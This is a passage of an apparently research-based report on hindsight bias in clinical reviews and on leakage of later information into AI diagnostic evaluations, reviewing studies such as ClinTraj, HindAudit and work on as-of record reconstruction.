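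But newer models can sometimes set an outcome aside. In an experiment in Jhang's *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), models read about 90 everyday situations, each with two possible consequences. They estimated the probability of each consequence, and did so again in separate sessions where they were told it had happened and instructed to judge from the situation alone. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash all gave slightly lower estimates when they knew the outcome. Allowing for chance, the decrease was at least 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model and setting.

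The instruction made a clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose estimates were 3.9 points higher without it. For Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high setting, the difference was only 0.9 points. Jhang does not know why the estimates moved away from the outcome. The models may have overcorrected, and they may also have seen these public examples in training. The experiment doesn't rule out outcome bias, because the models only estimated probabilities and did not rate anyone's decision.

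### Lessons that agents draw from bad luck

Nakayashiki's October 2026 study is more relevant to the problem of labels because it examines how a judgment affects a later decision. Some AI agents write lessons after each task and read them before the next one. To test whether these lessons pass on chance results, Nakayashiki built 256 simulated tasks, each with two tools that do the same job at the same cost. In a sample task, a log shows that one tool succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs and the other in 145 of 240. An agent sensibly picks the better tool, but the tool fails because of a temporary error.

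One more failure lowers the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%, so the agent should use it again. A model wrote a lesson about the failed run, using instructions from ReasoningBank, a published method. A new session of the same model then read the lesson, the log and the result of the previous run, and chose a tool for the next run.

Across 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note instead. Although a lesson is not a training label, it can mislead a later decision-maker in the same way, by passing on a judgment based on a single outcome. In this experiment the log was still available to correct the mistake, whereas a model trained on a panel's marks may never see the evidence behind them.

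Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 27.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in one lesson that "One failure is expected variance". Most of the effect came from tasks where the log did not include a statement that failures were independent, so it might have been reasonable to suspect that the tool was still broken. A smaller effect remained where the log ruled this out, and choosing the worse tool there was a clear mistake.

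Good luck did much less harm. After the worse tool happened to succeed, the models chose it again in only 0.4% of cases. Nakayashiki suggests that the instructions may explain the difference, but has not checked this. After a failure, ReasoningBank prompts the model to explain why the run failed and how to prevent a repeat, which implies that somebody made a mistake. Hospital panels get a similar cue when they receive only cases labelled as incidents.

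### Remedies

Telling reviewers about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. In their review, Motavalli and Nestel found no evidence that knowing about the bias helps, and the students in the experiment by Salmen and colleagues showed the bias even after receiving an explanation of it.

Hiding the outcome is the most direct remedy, and may help even after people have seen it. Salmen and colleagues showed some students a scenario with its outcome, then presented it again without the outcome. The average estimate fell from 58.9% to 49.2%, almost the same as when students didn't know the outcome. The researchers think that people take a prominent outcome as a hint to use it, even when the instructions say otherwise. Two weeks later, the students' answers followed the last estimate they had given, whether or not it was biased. A doctor who knows how a real patient died may find the outcome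 harder to put aside than a student who has read about an invented hurricane, so it is safer to choose reviewers who have never seen the outcome.

Asking reviewers for a judgment before revealing the outcome is not enough if they can revise it afterwards. Almeida and colleagues report that participants in Kneer and Skoczeń's experiment gave similar probabilities before they learned the outcome, but still disagreed afterwards about probability, negligence and blame. A developer who wants an unbiased label should therefore save and use the first judgment. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical AI systems, similarly judges each decision as of the time it was made and leaves later evidence to a separate check.

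If reviewers must know the outcome, they can explain how the same early facts could have led to a different one. For the chest-pain patient, they might describe how pneumonia or heart failure could have caused the same pulse and oxygen level. According to Motavalli and Nestel, this was the only method that had consistently reduced hindsight bias in experiments. They advise asking for two or three alternatives at most, because people who struggle to think of more may take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened.

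Asking a language model for several numbers is a different exercise, and it did not help in Jhang's experiment. Knowing the outcome pushed the answers of Gemini 3.8 Flash, at its high setting, about 4.5 points further toward that outcome when the model gave five weighted estimates instead of one.

Another way to reduce the bias is to show reviewers both endings. In another of Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments, each person judged the same behaviour once with a harmless ending and once with a harmful one. The ending then had only a small effect on judgments of probability, recklessness and negligence, but people still assigned more blame and punishment after harm. GPT-4 followed the same pattern. The effect on blame grew for Claude 2.1, and nearly all the effects grew for Llama 2. This remedy seems to work better for questions about risk than for questions about fault, and a developer can't assume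 that it will work for a particular model.

Showing different endings to different reviewers is a good way to measure the bias. Using the method of the anaesthetists' study, a developer could give half the panel a chart with a normal scan and the other half a chart with a scan showing a clot, then compare their marks for the 9:00 decision. Any consistent difference must come from the ending. Mixing ordinary cases with incidents makes it harder for reviewers to assume that somebody made a mistake, although each chart still shows the outcome.

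Nakayashiki tried two changes to the instructions for models that write lessons. The first was a three-sentence note prompting the model to consider whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew before the outcome. It lowered the rate of worse choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. The second used the same wording after successes and failures and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change, which lowered the rate to 3.1%. Neither change helped every model. Mistral Large 4 chose the worse tool in 16.9% of cases with the original instructions, 18.4% with the note and 15.2% with the neutral wording.

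These experiments show that reviewers' marks can become less biased. None of them involved training a model on the corrected judgments, so they don't show how much a model's advice would improve.

### What a reviewer can learn from the outcome

There is a good argument for letting at least some reviewers see how a case ended, because knowing about a bad outcome can help them notice real dangers. The doctors who learned of the homicide noticed warnings in the patient's letter. Those warnings were available to the first doctor, who may have missed them, and a reviewer who did not know the outcome might have missed them too.

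An outcome can also be evidence about the odds. Suppose a reviewer thinks the clot rate among patients like this one is equally likely to be 2% or 20%, so she estimates the next patient's risk at 11%. If one such patient has a clot, the higher rate becomes ten times as likely as the lower one, and her estimate should rise to about 18%. Some of the shift that psychologists call hindsight bias may be reasonable learning of this kind. However, the doctor didn't have this evidence when making the decision, so it should improve advice for future patients without counting against that doctor.

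The reviewer must also know how the hospital chose the case. If it chose the case because the patient had a clot, the clot is not evidence of how common clots are, and her estimate should stay at 11%. A panel that sees only missed diagnoses can easily forget this.

Teaching reviewers to disregard outcomes could also lead them to miss useful information. In Nakayashiki's experiment, every failure was a temporary error, so ignoring it was always right. If the tool had actually broken, the neutral instructions might have led the model to ignore a useful warning.

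A hospital could have someone who knows the outcome search the early record for warnings and list them. Other doctors, who don't know the outcome, would then read those facts alongside similar ones from patients who did well. Their judgments about whether the facts had justified a scan at 9:00 would become the labels.

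## How can an auditor rebuild what was known at each decision?

Doctors can judge the 9:00 decision on its merits only if they see the chart as it stood at 9:00. Hospitals rarely keep that version, so an auditor has to rebuild it from the finished record. The result, an as-of reconstruction, shows only what was visible at a chosen past moment.

### The several times of one fact

Even a simple blood result has many different times attached to it. Albu and colleagues list when the doctor orders the test, when the ward plans to take the sample, when a nurse takes it, and when the laboratory releases a preliminary and then a final result. An auditor mostly needs to know when the event happened, when someone produced the result, when the record system stored it, and when the decision-maker could see it.

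Suppose a nurse draws a patient's blood at 8:00 to measure potassium, which can disturb the heartbeat when it is too high. The laboratory finishes the measurement at 10:15 and posts a dangerously high value, 6.4, at 10:30. At 14:00 the staff discover that they swapped two patients' samples, and they replace the 6.4 with the correct value, a normal 4.2.

Corrections like this add a second condition to the information set: an item belongs to it at time t only if it had arrived by t and nobody had withdrawn it by then. If value v appeared on the doctor's screen at a(v) and someone withdrew it at w(v), the rule is

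a(v) ≤ t < w(v).

The table compares what the doctor could see with two common shortcuts, both of which use only the final value:

| Decision time | What the doctor could see | Final value, dated by the sample | Final value, dated by the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | No result yet | 4.2 | No result |
| 11:00 | 6.4 | 4.2 | No result |
| 15:00 | 4.2, marked as a correction | 4.2 | 4.2 |

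A doctor who gives a drug to lower potassium at 11:00 is responding reasonably to the 6.4 reading. The first shortcut makes it look as if the doctor treated a patient with normal potassium, and a model trained on this row would learn to do the same. The other makes it look as if the doctor didn't wait for a result. By 15:00 the 6.4 is no longer evidence about the patient, but the auditor should keep a note of it because it explains the earlier treatment.

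According to Albu and colleagues, laboratory values rarely change once posted, and when they do, the update usually comes within minutes or hours. For most results, the final value is therefore the same as the one first posted, but without a history of changes the auditor can't tell which results were updated.

### Databases that keep both times

Some databases store two times for every fact. Valid time is when the fact was true in the world, and transaction time is when the database received it. TDWI's *What Is Temporal Data Modeling* (2026) gives the example of an incident that happens in November but enters the database in January. The incident counts toward the company's actual risk in November, but an auditor who wants to know what staff could have looked up that month should leave it out.

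A table with both times is called bitemporal. For the potassium result it would look like this:

| Potassium | True of the patient at | In the database from | In the database until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 | 8:00 | 10:30 | 14:00 |
| 4.2 | 8:00 | 14:00 | Now |

The auditor can ask for the table as it stood at 11:00 and get 6.4, or ask for the best current knowledge about 8:00 and get 4.2. The standard for the database language SQL has included commands for such tables since 2011. But most database systems are still designed around the current state of the world, and commercial products have added queries about past states only gradually, according to Böhlen, Dignös and colleagues in *Temporal Data Management*.

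Transaction time also shows only when a particular database stored a value. Many hospitals copy their records into a separate data warehouse for research. If the copy runs at midnight, the warehouse receives only the 4.2 and stamps it with midnight. Even a bitemporal warehouse then can't show what the doctors knew at 11:00, so the auditor has to go back to the system they used.

### Rebuilding the record in order

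The auditor starts by fixing the decision time, which Ramadan and colleagues advise doing before choosing any inputs. Someone who picks the time after reading the whole chart may easily settle on 10:55, when the scan was nearly finished and its result almost available. If the only trace of the decision is the scan order, the cut-off should fall just before the order, so that the record doesn't contain the decision under review.

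Next, the auditor removes everything the record system stored or displayed only after the decision. Ramadan and colleagues suggest drawing each patient's timeline by storage time, which makes it easier to see how the record grew.

The filter leaves gaps where staff overwrote an entry, and the auditor fills them from the change log. For the chest-pain patient, the auditor would use the log to restore "chest pain" as the working diagnosis at 9:00.

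The auditor places entries with an uncertain time at the latest plausible moment. For example, if a nurse's observations are all timed at exactly 8:00, they go at the end of the shift. This can make a sound decision look like a guess, so the auditor can repeat the review with the earliest plausible times and see whether the verdict changes.

The remaining items are either observations or conclusions. An oxygen saturation of 93% is an observation, and "probably an embolism" is a doctor's conclusion from it. Both belong to the information set if they were on the screen before the decision, and someone judging the doctor should see both. But if the auditor wants to know whether a model could have reached the same conclusion, the model shouldn't be shown the doctor's. It is therefore best to store conclusions separately and decide for each review whether to show them.

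Finally, the auditor lists what the record can't supply, such as earlier values of fields that have no change log, or conversations nobody wrote down. Without this list, reviewers could mistake a blank in the chart for evidence that there was nothing to record.

Albu and colleagues describe a good check on the software that rebuilds these records. The developer runs it once on the complete admission, asking for the record at each decision time, and once on data that arrive piece by piece up to that time. The two results should be identical. Albu and colleagues also recommend reading a random sample of admissions for impossible sequences, such as intensive-care measurements from before the patient reached intensive care. These checks catch programming errors, including time-zone mistakes, but not a nurse's entry with the wrong time, because both runs would contain the same mistake.

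### Judging a central bank on the figures it had

Economists face the same problem when they judge past interest-rate decisions. Governments revise their early estimates of output and prices for years, so today's databases show figures that central bankers didn't have at the time. According to *How Do Data Revisions Affect the Evaluation and Conduct of Monetary Policy?* (2004), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, most economic series are revised, but exchange rates and the prices of securities generally are not. An auditor can therefore take an old exchange rate from today's database, but not an old output figure.

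A common standard for such decisions is the Taylor rule, which the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993. It recommends an interest rate of

rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap,

where the output gap is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds the level it can sustain. Suppose that inflation is 3% and the bank's staff estimate a gap of −2%. The rule recommends 4.5%, and the bank sets that rate. Years later, revised data put the gap at +1%, for which the rule would have recommended 6%. A historian who uses the revised data would conclude that the bank set its rate 1.5 points too low, although it followed the rule exactly.

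Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, measured this difference for the United States. Orphanides built a database of the estimates and forecasts for each current quarter, using only information available at the time, and worked out what the rule would have recommended. These recommendations differed considerably from those based on revised data. The recommendations for a given quarter were also still changing substantially a year later.

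Revised data also mislead anyone trying to infer how the Federal Reserve reacts to the economy from its past decisions, because the resulting formula links interest rates to figures that officials had not seen when they set those rates. A model trained on the potassium record would make the same mistake if it learned that doctors treat a value of 4.2.

In a later paper, *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (2002), Orphanides applied the Taylor rule to the data published during the 1970s, a decade of high inflation. The resulting rates were close to those the Federal Reserve had actually set. Critics who blame its officials for departing from the rule may therefore be relying on figures published later.

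### Replaying 300 hospital cases

The most thorough medical example is the November 2026 audit *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*. Its stepwise evaluation procedure, ClinTraj, releases a case's evidence in order and requires a decision at each step. The researchers replayed 96 cardiology admissions to a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 cardiology admissions from MIMIC-IV, and 108 teaching cases from the public benchmark ASCENT. The 300 cases contain 1,298 checkpoints, at which an AI system has to propose diagnoses, tests and treatments, and recommend whether the patient should stay in hospital.

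MIMIC-IV logs when laboratory and radiology results entered the system, and the ASCENT cases are already divided into stages. The Chinese records were harder to reconstruct because they described each stay in free text that mixed results with doctors' opinions. A language model split this text into single events, each with the day the information became available and a quotation that had to match the original word for word. The model had to infer about a third of the dates. The events covered 94% of the text on average, and the researchers excluded four of the original 100 records because too much was missing.

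ClinTraj releases a result at the end of the day the hospital reported it. It shows treatments and procedures only at the checkpoint after the day they took place, and withholds an event with an inferred date until the latest plausible day. It also hides doctors' assessments, plans and diagnoses, along with any findings in the same passages. However, the admission notes in 79 of the 96 Chinese cases contained a diagnosis from the referring clinic. The ward doctors had this diagnosis too, so it isn't later information, but it gave the AI systems a head start.

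Three people with clinical backgrounds, from a pool of ten, rated each decision in a sample of 300 complete runs. A run is one system's path through one case. They scored whether each decision was clinically acceptable and, separately, how much harm it could foreseeably cause if someone followed it. They saw the evidence in order and couldn't revise a rating after submitting it. Senior physicians settled the widest disagreements. A language model also rated every run, and the researchers used its scores to choose the sample and to weight the human ratings to represent all 1,289 runs.

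Both the human raters and the language model knew the patient's final diagnosis, though not the evidence that arrived after each checkpoint. The researchers wanted them to notice risks that were missed during care, but acknowledged that this invites hindsight bias. They therefore gave the language model four rules:

- Judge each decision on the evidence available at its checkpoint.
- Accept any alternative that is clinically defensible.
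- Do not penalise a system for missing the final diagnosis before the evidence supports it.
- Rate potential harm as moderate or severe only if there is a credible consequence for this patient, and not merely because the diagnosis differs.

Such instructions have done little to reduce hindsight bias in people. The researchers report no ratings made without the final diagnosis, so the amount of remaining bias is unknown.

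The main results cover runs that ended in an acceptable final diagnosis:

| Source | Passed through a potentially harmful decision | Passed through an unacceptable decision | Checkpoints per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% | 24.8% | 4.8 |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% | 51.0% | 5.8 |
| ASCENT | 39.6% | 24.3% | 2.7 |

"Potentially harmful" here means a credible risk of moderate or severe harm. The figures are uncertain, with a 95% interval of 43% to 67% for the Chinese hospital. The three sources also aren't directly comparable, because two of the most capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ran only on the Chinese cases. The Chinese figure was 63.6% for the three single models that ran on every source. Longer cases give a system more chances to go wrong, which may partly explain ASCENT's low figure.

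Even the better models could reach the right diagnosis and still give unsafe advice. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its Chinese cases, but 35.2% of those runs included a potentially harmful decision. Across all systems on these cases, the most common failure was leaving out an urgent action (42%), followed by settling on a diagnosis too early (15%).

The raters often disagreed about harm, with agreement of 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model rated 50% of decisions as potentially harmful, compared with 23.5% in the human ratings, so its scores are a poor guide to how much harm there was. The study also didn't rate the decisions of the doctors who treated these patients, so it can't show whether the AI systems were more dangerous than people.

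In a second experiment, the researchers stopped runs at the first error and gave the system a correction, written using only the evidence visible when the error occurred. A correction that explained the problem fixed 73.6% of errors by the next checkpoint, compared with 24.8% for a bare instruction to reconsider. But a new, potentially harmful decision followed within two checkpoints in 30.2% of cases, compared with 19.7% after the bare instruction. The researchers suspect that systems sometimes kept following a correction after new results had made it outdated. Each correction should therefore be timestamped too, to show which evidence it was based on.

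### What happened when models saw the whole record

The researchers also ran the Chinese cases without holding anything back except the doctors' opinions. At every checkpoint, five models received all the results from the whole stay, but still had to give the decision for that checkpoint. The language model scored these runs, so its figures are best used for comparing the two conditions:

| Measure | Evidence in steps | Complete record |
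|---|---|---|
| Runs with an acceptable final diagnosis | 77.4% | 77.8% |
| Runs with an unacceptable earlier decision | 55.3% | 88.7% |
| Runs with a potentially harmful earlier decision | 80.4% | 89.4% |
| Earlier decisions that named the final diagnosis | 87.4% | 90.9% |
| Earlier decisions that were defensible at the time | 69.7% | 41.9% |

Each piece of evidence had a random four-character code, and the models had to cite the codes they relied on. When the models had the complete record, 52.8% of their decisions before the last checkpoint cited a result that did not yet exist. An evaluator who compared these decisions only with the final diagnosis would have rated them slightly better than decisions made in steps.

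Including the later results in the models' inputs also changed what they recommended at admission. Gemma-3-27B ordered 0.67 fewer immediate tests per patient and recommended 0.53 more treatments than when the evidence arrived in steps. This is the same mistake as treating the chest-pain patient at 9:00 without a scan, except that here the later facts were in the model's inputs rather than its training labels.

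The fall in defensible decisions mostly reflects how readily models use later information when they have it, even when the instructions name an earlier decision time. It doesn't mean that their medical reasoning got worse. The language model that scored the decisions saw only the evidence up to the checkpoint, so claims based on later results looked unsupported. Such claims make up 995 of the 1,379 additional faults it found when the models had the complete record.

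### Reviewers who don't know the ending

Yang and colleagues propose a stricter guard against hindsight than ClinTraj's. In their as-of reference, reviewers see only what was visible at each hour and don't know how the case ended. They judge whether the record already contained enough information to recognise that the patient was departing from the expected course.

In one example, reviewers judge whether a patient is recovering as expected on the third day after an operation on the pancreas. They see the observations, the fluid from the surgical drain and the laboratory results available by 6:00. The records include patients who developed complications and patients who did not. A patient who gets worse and then recovers without help still counts as having departed from the expected course, so the outcome can't prove the reviewers right or wrong.

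A reviewer who reads several hours of the same case could still let later facts influence an earlier judgment. Yang and colleagues suggest either revealing the record in order and locking each rating before showing the next part, or giving different hours of the case to different reviewers.

The reviewers judge only at set times, so they can only narrow down when a change became recognisable to an interval. If they find nothing unusual at 6:00 but a clear change at 12:00, it became recognisable between those times. If the ward doctors then ordered a scan at 17:00, a model that raised an alarm at 14:00 was three hours ahead of their first recorded reaction. An alarm at 5:00 would count as a forecast, since there was not yet enough to recognise, and an alarm at 9:00 could be either a forecast or recognition. A developer who knew only that staff recorded a complication the next morning might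 think even an alarm at 18:00 came well ahead, although the doctors had already ordered the scan.

The interval shows when the evidence was sufficient, which can be later than when the illness began. Creatinine, a substance in the blood that doctors measure to check the kidneys, can take hours or days to rise after the kidneys start to fail. A reviewer could not fairly blame a doctor for missing the problem before that rise.

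Yang and colleagues haven't tried the method on any data. It would take a lot of skilled labour, so they suggest using it on a sample chosen in advance, with a second reviewer rereading part of it. They also point out that agreement between reviewers shows that the ratings are reproducible, not that they are correct. For the chest-pain patient, an auditor could use the same arrangement but ask instead whether the facts known at 9:00 justified a scan.

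### What a reconstruction cannot recover

The record leaves out some of what people knew, such as what a patient told them at the bedside. Yang and colleagues point out that a missing note of suspicion doesn't prove nobody was suspicious. If an auditor finds nothing in the 9:00 record to explain the scan, the fair entry is "reason not recorded". Asking the doctor months later may fill the gap, but by then the doctor knows what the scan showed.

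No filter can make up for missing logs. MIMIC-IV, for example, contains only the final diagnosis codes for each stay and no record of how they changed. An auditor could use codes from earlier stays instead, but Ramadan and colleagues warn that even these may change while a hospital and an insurer dispute a bill. A hospital that wants to audit its future decisions can avoid this problem by saving each version of a record.

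An auditor can't recover the results of tests that nobody did. ClinTraj replays each stay as it happened, so a system that requests a scan the doctors never ordered gets no result. Less obviously, if the doctors ordered a scan that the system never requests, the system still receives the result at a later checkpoint. Raters can mark the omission as a mistake, but the system doesn't have to manage the rest of the case without the scan, as it would if doctors followed its advice.

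A replay can show whether a test was reasonable on the evidence at the time, but not what would have happened if the doctors had chosen differently. The auditor can't fill this gap with averages from other patients, because doctors chose whom to scan. If a patient was never scanned, the rebuilt record should list the scan as "not done", not as "normal".

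## How do models perform when later information is removed?

To evaluate a diagnostic model step by step, a developer needs an opening description of each patient and test results to release on request. Both usually come from hospital records or case reports completed after the diagnosis was known. If either contains later information, the model scores higher than it would with a new patient.

### Three routes into a benchmark

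Zhu and colleagues built an audit called HindAudit to find out where later information enters evaluations and how much it matters. They used 27,489 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, one per patient, covering 50 common groups of diagnoses. The audit follows three channels through which this information can enter. Two run through the simulator, a program that makes up results for tests the hospital never did. Developers often give the simulator the final diagnosis, and usually also the patient's history as written up at discharge. The third is the case text that the evaluated model reads.

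To measure the effect of the case text, the researchers prepared several versions of the same admissions. Four language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters read one version at a time and chose among the 50 groups, so guessing would be right 2% of the time. The table shows how often they chose correctly:

| What the models read | 1,053 cases | Same cases, diagnosis names deleted | 1,091 other patients |
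|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2% | 20.1% | 23.5% |
| Arrival record, with vital signs and earlier illnesses | 25.4% | 21.4% | 25.0% |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7% | 36.1% | 36.2% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% | 41.7% | 43.1% |

The researchers found the gap while exploring the first set of cases, so they wrote down a rule for confirming it before running the models on other patients. The rule required accuracy to be at least 5 points higher with each of the two finished texts than with the arrival record, and the differences were 11 and 18 points. Writing style explains little of the gap, since accuracy rose by only 1.5 points when a model rewrote the arrival record as a narrative.

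The gap was widest for conditions that doctors usually confirm with a scan or a procedure. The summaries raised accuracy by 48 points for intestinal obstruction, 45 for abdominal hernia and 34 for stroke, but didn't help with headache or nausea. For patients with an obstruction, the text gave the model some of the information a scan would have provided, so it is a poor test of whether the model would order that scan.

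Zhu and colleagues also let six models order up to eight examinations, with real results, before making a diagnosis. These models were right in 30.7% of cases when they started from the arrival record, 37.9% with the summary and 43.2% with the discharge history. The models ranked in nearly the same order with all three starting texts, so a benchmark whose texts include hindsight may still show which model is better, though not how good it is. The extra information barely reduced the number of examinations they requested, from an average of 6.0 per case with the arrival record to 5.8 with the discharge history.

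### Why deleting the diagnosis doesn't help

Developers commonly reject case texts that name the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues applied a published filter that uses a language model to check each summary for this. It rejected 34.6% of the summaries, but 46.9% of those that passed still contained a word for the diagnosis. Deleting such words from every version lowered all the scores by 3 to 5 points and left the gap as wide as before.

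Other words carry the same information. For bleeding in the gut, the most informative words included "melena", the medical term for stools blackened by digested blood. For pulmonary embolism, they included "pleuritic", which describes pain that sharpens with each breath, and the abbreviation "pe".

The researchers illustrate the problem with an invented patient. Her arrival record describes a 68-year-old woman with weakness, a fast pulse and low blood pressure. The summary written later includes two days of black, tarry stools and daily ibuprofen for her knee. Almost any doctor reading it would suspect bleeding, even though the summary never mentions it.

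This example also shows why the gap is an upper bound on the effect of hindsight. The woman may have described her stools to the first doctor who asked, in which case the detail belongs in the information set. Or whoever wrote the summary may have picked the detail out of a long conversation because an examination had since found the bleeding. MIMIC-IV has no bedside note to show which happened, so the 14 and 20 points include both hindsight and ordinary history-taking.

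Replacing words with a marker can make the removed information easier to infer. A simple text classifier identified the diagnosis in 49.1% of the original summaries and in 52.5% of those where a marker replaced each diagnosis name. The number and position of the markers probably showed how often the diagnosis was mentioned. Deleting the words instead avoids this problem.

### What the simulator knows

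Giving the simulator the diagnosis had much less effect. Zhu and colleagues measured this with judges, which are statistical models trained on real laboratory results to predict the diagnosis. If the simulator's results revealed the diagnosis, the judges should predict it more accurately. Adding the diagnosis to the simulator's input raised their accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

One likely reason is that the discharge history had already given the simulator nearly all the information. A text classifier that read only this history picked the right group in 55.9% of cases, while a judge that read all the real examination results did so in 40.0%. The simulated results were also less informative than real ones. General-purpose language models acting as simulators kept only 16% to 32% of the real diagnostic signal as measured by one judge, and 43% to 62% as measured by another.

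A weak average signal doesn't rule out inflated scores. In 175 cases where laboratory results usually settle the diagnosis, the larger of the two diagnostic models had the right answer among its top five 9.1 percentage points more often when the simulator was given the diagnosis and full history than when it was given only sex and main complaint. The simulator may have made the patients more typical of their diagnoses. With the full case, it changed 61% of unexpectedly normal results to the typical abnormal value, compared with 39% with only sex and main complaint. This analysis was exploratory, and the simulator audit covers only laboratory results. Simulated scan reports are written in free text, which leaves more room for hints.

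### Hindsight gain

Some systems carry a memory from one case to the next, and this memory needs a cut-off too. *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies search systems that find tables and text passages and use earlier searches to rank the results. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well such a system would have worked on 1 March. If she restores the documents as they stood that day but leaves in place a search log that runs to December, she evaluates a system that never existed, because its rankings can draw on searches made after 1 March.

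Zhou and colleagues call the resulting error hindsight gain:

HG = m(F) − m(P)

Here m is any measure of quality, P is the result with the memory available at the time, and F is the result when the memory also includes later searches. The query, the documents, the index and the number of remembered searches the system can use are the same in both, so only the timing of the memory differs.

The researchers measured the share of needed items that appeared among the first 100 results. They tested every combination of three data sets, two query orders and two search methods, and the hindsight gain was between 2.6 and 5.2 points in all 12. For queries on five topics with real dates, the gain was 2.7 points.

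A difference of a few points can change how a system is judged. The main type of memory in the study made searches worse than no memory, and including later searches hid 33% to 48% of the loss. Suppose a system finds 70% of the needed items without memory and 64% with the memory available at the time. If including later searches raises the second figure to 66.4%, the evaluator will report a loss of 3.6 points when the true loss is 6. For a simulated memory that stored helpful feedback, the real benefit was 4.7 to 19.0 points, and including later searches added another 4.1 to 9.6.

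The study pairs this measure with a temporal violation rate, which is the share of the remembered searches used for a query that happened after that query. The rate must be zero for every query, since the score does not measure whether the evidence was available in time.

A hospital could calculate hindsight gain for advice by scoring a model once on the complete record and once on the record as it stood at the time of the decision. The gain depends heavily on which outputs the hospital scores. In the ClinTraj replay, the complete record hardly changed the share of correct final diagnoses but sharply lowered the share of defensible earlier decisions.

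### Choosing evidence before seeing it

Without the later facts, a model has to look for evidence itself. Ling tried to measure how well models do this by splitting each case into an opening description and a list of separate facts. In the foresight condition, the model asks for one piece of information at a time, and a matching program returns at most one fact from the list. In the hindsight condition, the model reads the whole list, without the diagnosis, and ranks the six most useful facts. A fresh call to the model then diagnoses the case from the opening description and the facts obtained.

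| Requests made or facts picked | Foresight | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8% | 55.8% |
| 3 | 33.1% | 73.5% |
| 6 | 42.0% | 75.7% |
| 12 (140 of the 181 cases) | 47.9% | 77.1% |

The study's main text attributes these figures to GPT-5.5, but according to the more detailed appendices, DeepSeek V3.2 chose the evidence and made the diagnoses, while GPT-5.5 only graded them. In a smaller comparison on 59 cases, GPT-5.5 itself was right 47.5% of the time after three requests and 66.1% with three facts picked afterwards. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 54.2% and 62.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

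Ling concludes that models recognise useful evidence once they see it but often fail to look for it. A gap in accuracy between picking facts from a completed case and ordering tests can't show this alone, because even a perfect doctor would have one. Suppose ten diseases are equally likely and each has its own test, which is positive only for that disease. A doctor who may order three tests will find the disease in 30% of cases. In the other 70%, she has to guess among the seven remaining diseases, which brings her total accuracy to 40%, and no strategy does better. Someone who picks three facts from the completed case will include the positive result and be right every time, a gap of 60 points.

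The matching program also accounts for some of the failures. In one case, a 22-year-old man has a swollen, painful finger, and the correct diagnosis is a torn tendon. The two most useful facts are that his finger caught in another player's jersey and that he can't bend the tip. The model asked about the finger's range of motion, but the program returned a tenderness finding it had already given. When the model later asked about injuries, the program found no match. When the model requested blood counts, the program returned a blood pressure reading. The model's final diagnosis was an infected joint.

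Across all 181 cases, 41% of the first six requests produced no new fact, so three requests yielded 2.1 facts on average. When Ling gave the hindsight condition the same number of facts as foresight had obtained in each case, its accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.0%, still 30 points above foresight. Letting the model choose from a menu of 103 kinds of information didn't narrow the gap at three requests, but the menu choices went through the same matching program, which could still be contributing to the gap.

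The choice of cases also matters. Ling began with 320 cases, kept the 190 that the model solved when given all the information, and then dropped nine for other reasons. This helps separate poor questioning from ignorance of the disease, but it also favours the hindsight condition, which comes closest to showing everything. In a separate set of 200 cases, without this requirement and with different simulated patients, the model was right in 16.0% of cases after three turns of questions and in 36.0% with three facts picked afterwards, a gap of 20 points, or half the gap in the first set.

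Comparing questioners that all lack the results is a better way to measure how much a model's questioning could improve. Ling did this with the same 200 cases. After 16 turns, a standard questioning procedure led to the right diagnosis in 23.5% of them, and a more structured one called REFINE did so in 38.0%. The hindsight condition, which had more facts than either, reached 53.0%. Better questioning therefore closed about half the gap between the standard procedure and the hindsight condition, so at least that much of the standard procedure's shortfall was avoidable.

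Ling also took cases where foresight had led to a wrong diagnosis and added the fact ranked most useful in hindsight. In a group of 33 cases, this corrected between 39% and 48% of the diagnoses, depending on when the fact was added, while adding another unseen fact from the same case corrected 3% to 9%. The effect was smaller in an earlier version with 114 cases, at 16.7% against 5.3%. Missing evidence evidently contributed to the errors, but most of the diagnoses were still wrong after the most useful fact was added.

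### Diagnosing too early

A model also has to detect when it has too little information. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Safe-Psych, a set of 1,048 notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital. Each note has up to five sections, such as the presenting symptoms, the psychiatrist's examination and the results of psychological tests. The model starts with the first section and gets the next one each time it requests more information. The case ends when it gives a diagnosis.

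Two psychiatrists marked the earliest section of the note at which each diagnosis was justified, and a third settled disagreements about whether a note contained enough information at all. A diagnosis counts as premature if it is made before the marked section and on time if it is made at that section.

When the instructions asked for a diagnosis and added only that more information might follow, the great majority of diagnoses came too early. In cases where the psychiatrists thought the first section was insufficient, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral 3.1 asked for more information more than half the time, GPT-5.4 about a quarter of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash less than 10% of the time. But a model that answered at once was following its instructions, so the result is better evidence about how a hospital should word them than about what the models can do.

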